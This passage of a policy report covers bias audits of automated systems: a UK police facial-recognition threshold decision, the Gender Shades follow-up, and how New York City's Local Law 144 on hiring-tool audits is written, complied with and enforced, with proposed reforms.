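Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

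It's hard to tell how many of the lost matches were correct. In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and only about 8% of the correct matches, which suggests that police mostly lost bad leads. But a blurred picture gets a lower score even when the match is correct, so they may have lost many good leads too. The police could have checked by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

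The journalists could not learn which threshold the police now use because the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose it. The Home Office did say that the algorithm found the correct match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. If that figure comes from the NPL's test, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

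The government's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every match. It reissued guidance, bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were also still using version 5.5 of the software, while the vendor was selling version 5.9 and said its updates had significantly reduced bias.

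The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. It also found weaknesses in the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed other evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. It is unclear whether the replacement algorithm is in use yet. A week before the inspectorate's report, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

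The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, wants every police force to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from the choice of people on a watchlist (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Those tests should cover every threshold a force might use, not just the current one. The same applies to an employer or hospital that can change its threshold in seconds. It should check each group's results at the new threshold before making the change, and record who approved it and why.

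## Publishing results, fixing faults and enforcing the duty to audit

If the results of the police face-matching test had been published immediately, journalists and defence lawyers could have asked about them while police chiefs were choosing the threshold. But a report helps such readers only if they can tell what the auditor tested and how far to trust the result.

### What a usable report contains

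Most of what readers need fits on one page. The first page might look like this for the employer in the invented hiring case:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 until 14 June, then version 4.3, with the same threshold all year. In use since March 2024. Separate results for each version follow |
| Data | All 10,000 applications from January to December, from the employer's own records |
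| Missing cases | 3,100 applicants did not state their ethnicity, and 800 of them reached a recruiter |
| Main result | 1,800 of 6,000 men and 960 of 4,000 women reached a recruiter. The impact ratio is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Faults | The system lowers a CV's score if it labels a career gap "maternity leave". The vendor has until 1 March to correct this |
| Limits | The audit did not cover people who abandoned the form, or interviews |
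| Auditor's ties | The $40,000 fee is in escrow and makes up 6% of the firm's income. The firm has audited this employer once before. Nobody on the team holds shares in the employer or the vendor |

Published audits often leave out basic facts. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 bias audits of hiring tools in New York City. They could not find the date the tool was first used in 86% of the audits, or the job it was used for in 62%. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a year-to-year change came from the tool or from the applicants. They recommend that audits use a standard, machine-readable format and name the people responsible for acting on the results.

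Missing cases can change a result, so the report should show by how much. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 women (30%) and 32% of men, an impact ratio of 0.94, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all 100 were women, and that the tool rejected or selected every one:

Lowest rate = 120 ÷ (400 + 100) = 24%, a ratio of 0.75

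Highest rate = (120 + 100) ÷ (400 + 100) = 44%, a ratio of 1.38

The employer knows how many of the 100 the tool selected, and reporting that number would narrow the range. If the tool selected 30, the women's rate must be between 120 ÷ 470 and 150 ÷ 430. With the men's rate held at 32%, as in the first calculation, the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.09, a range less than half as wide.

An overall verdict is riskier. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They would allow verdicts only under clear, published guidelines. Until those exist, an auditor should report whether the system met the standard agreed before the audit, without using the word "fair".

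### From a finding to a repair

An audit report should assign each fault to someone with the power to fix it. If it assigns every fault to "the parties", each company can wait for the other to act. The vendor has to correct the maternity-leave penalty because it comes from the vendor's model, and the employer has to deal with a filter that rejects long career gaps because the employer switched it on.

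Applicants need protection until the repair is done. The employer could send every CV with a career gap to a recruiter while the vendor retrains the model. If either company disputes a finding, it should publish its reasons beside the finding.

After the repair, a tester repeats the failed cases in new wording, as red-teamers do. She also recalculates selection rates for every group, because a repair can have side effects, as Meta's correction for housing ads did.

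Repairing a model does not by itself help the women the old version rejected. The employer can rescore last year's applications with the new version. If 140 rejected applicants had a maternity gap and 50 of them now pass, the employer can invite those 50 to apply for the next vacancy.

### The Gender Shades follow-up

An early test of whether publication leads to repairs involved software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The audit, which named the companies, found that all three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

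Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the same three companies again, using the same photographs, and added two that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
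| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, and at the follow-up all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This doesn't rule out improvement across the whole industry, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may also have improved from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph the researchers used, and could have improved more on that kind than on others. The study is encouraging evidence that publicity works, but with five companies and no random assignment, it can't show how much of the improvement publicity caused.

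The circumstances were also favourable because the researchers named the companies that built the software, compared them with direct rivals, and chose what to publish. New York City's law on hiring tools provides for none of this.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed the bill in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The law took effect in January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, was still writing the rules. The department published two drafts and a final version, and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

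The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. It places no duties on the tool's vendor. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers early screening even if a person makes the final choice, but not software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not applied.

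Whether a tool is covered depends largely on how the employer uses it. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and three other factors 20% each therefore needs an audit. Another employer that weights the same tool's score and a recruiter's rating at 50% each doesn't, even though it gives the score more weight.

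*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examines the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. The rules also cover only tools in which a computer sets at least some of the weights, so a formula in which a manager personally deducts points for a career gap is exempt.

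An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it independently audited within the past year. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates the selection rates and impact ratios described earlier. For a tool that gives scores, she uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

The median is a poor cutoff because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the employer could still comply by publishing the ratio of 1.00.

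The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, or link to one there, before it uses the tool. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and each group's size, rate and ratio. It must stay up for six months after the tool's last use. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. These applicants can ask for another selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one.

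The department's guidance states that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, however low the ratios, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

### Which data the auditor may use

Auditors must normally use records of real decisions, but they may pool records from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for unrelated jobs. The rules set no minimum contribution, and an employer that has never used the tool need not contribute any records. A hospital with 200 applicants could therefore post an audit based mostly on records from a supermarket chain with 200,000 applicants.

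The auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors are not allowed to estimate race or sex from names, which avoids the errors such estimates cause. But this means that if an employer never asks applicants about their ethnicity, the audit can end up using data on fictional applicants.

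In practice, the 2% rule described earlier, which lets auditors omit impact ratios for small groups, mostly affects Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe $500 plus 364 × $1,500, or $546,500. Failing to notify applicants is also a separate violation, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine applies to each candidate.

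### Why so few audits are public

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job adverts. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

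The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants. It also included employers the researchers already knew had posted an audit, which probably made the rate higher than it would be in a random sample.

The search found no audit for 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them broke the law. If only 14 of the 267 used a covered tool, all of them complied, whereas if 140 did, the compliance rate was 10%. Nobody can tell from a missing audit whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also be breaking the law, for instance by using a tool while it waits for an auditor, or by withholding a bad result.

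The researchers then surveyed employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. One other employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, which would satisfy the law without making any tool fairer. The sample is too small to establish how many employers the law covers, but it shows how easily employers can conclude that it doesn't cover them.

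There is also some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

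An employer's lawyer could reasonably give that advice. A posted ratio of 0.7 is ready-made evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while an employer that posts nothing risks a fine only if the city discovers that it needed an audit.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and conducted by 11 auditors. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The team spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central list, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

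In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and nine ratios in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

Auditors based 75% of the reports on real records and 16% on test data. The other 9% did not make the source clear. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in the employer's tool. One auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores instead of scores from the tool, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

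Pooling caused confusion too. Several employers that used products from HireVue, a vendor of interviewing software, posted partly identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why. The rules allow pooling, so there may be an innocent explanation, but a job applicant reading one of these audits can't tell how much of it concerns the company she is applying to.

Missing answers were the most common weakness. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Using the method described above, the team calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which is very unlikely. When the team assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Even 28% is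 too high for a posted ratio of 0.85 to be reassuring.

Interviews by Groves and colleagues help to explain why the audits turned out this way. They invited 42 people who worked with the law and interviewed 16 of them between July and December 2023. Vendors often resisted handing over data, and their confidentiality agreements with employers made it harder to obtain. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows "that would give stellar results", but that they would never do so. Others reported that some auditors still guessed race from names, despite the ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

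The interviews also revealed disagreement about independence. Groves and colleagues report that some employers had another of their own departments conduct the audit, which seems to conflict with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer. The researchers spoke to a small group of volunteers who sell audits or related services, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. Some interviewees saw a benefit in the law, which had made clients write down for the first time what their systems did.

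### How the city has enforced the law

The department relies mainly on complaints, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her, and can't know how much weight the employer gave the score. Complaints also may not reach the department. The New York State Comptroller (the state's elected auditor, not the city comptroller who tested the chatbot) reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. When his staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

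For the review, published in December 2025, the state's auditors also looked at 32 companies whose posted audits the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

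The 17 were potential violations, and one company may account for several. But if even half of them were real, the department missed most of the problems at these companies. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that posted nothing, where the worst violations probably are.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first part of that reply is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations will find few. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them,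 or fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

That refusal matters because an employer who is unlikely to be caught can save money by skipping the audit. Suppose an audit costs $40,000, and an employer caught without one would be fined for 30 days of violations, or $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is $440. Raising the fine tenfold would increase that to $4,400, still far below the price of the audit.

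The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. The department's web page on hiring tools, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directs readers to the 2021 law and the 2023 rules and guidance. It is too early to tell whether employers with unaudited tools face a greater risk of enforcement than they did in 2025.

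### Changes that the evidence supports

New York's experience is better evidence of what went wrong than of what would work, because nobody has tried the alternatives on hiring tools. Still, most of the failures point to a fairly specific change:

| Finding | Change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it | More small employers have to pay for audits |
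| Audits are hard to find, and some disappear | Make employers file every audit in a permanent public register | A bad result becomes easier to use in court, so more employers may try to avoid filing |
| Vendors withhold data | Give vendors a legal duty to supply it | A city may lack power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or country may have to act |
| Pooled records hide an employer's own results | Require each employer's own figures beside the pooled ones | Small employers' figures will be very uncertain |
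| Scores above the median do not match real decisions | Calculate rates at the threshold the employer uses | Employers that change thresholds often need several sets of figures |
| Many applicants' groups are unknown | Require the selection rate for unknown applicants, and the range of possible ratios | Some ranges will be too wide to support any conclusion |
| Employers can ignore a bad result | Require a repair or a published justification when a ratio is below an agreed level | Employers may aim for the number instead of looking for faults |

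Wright and colleagues favour the first change most. An employer that believes it is exempt could also file a signed statement of its reasons, which would take little effort and which the city could check.

The last change would make it riskier for employers to reveal bad results, which could increase the temptation to hide them. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have no safe harbour for results they publish. A full exemption from lawsuits would go too far, since rejected applicants would lose their remedy in return only for the publication of results. A narrower safe harbour could waive the city's own penalties for, say, 90 days while an employer repairs a fault it has reported, and leave applicants free to sue.

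None of this will achieve much if the city waits for complaints. It could choose 50 employers at random each year and require them to show which tools they use, how much weight they give the scores, and any audits they have. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If 10% of employers were breaking the law, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. The inspections would also let the city estimate the share of employers breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues could not do. If ten of the 50 were in breach, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 33%, and the city could publish that estimate.
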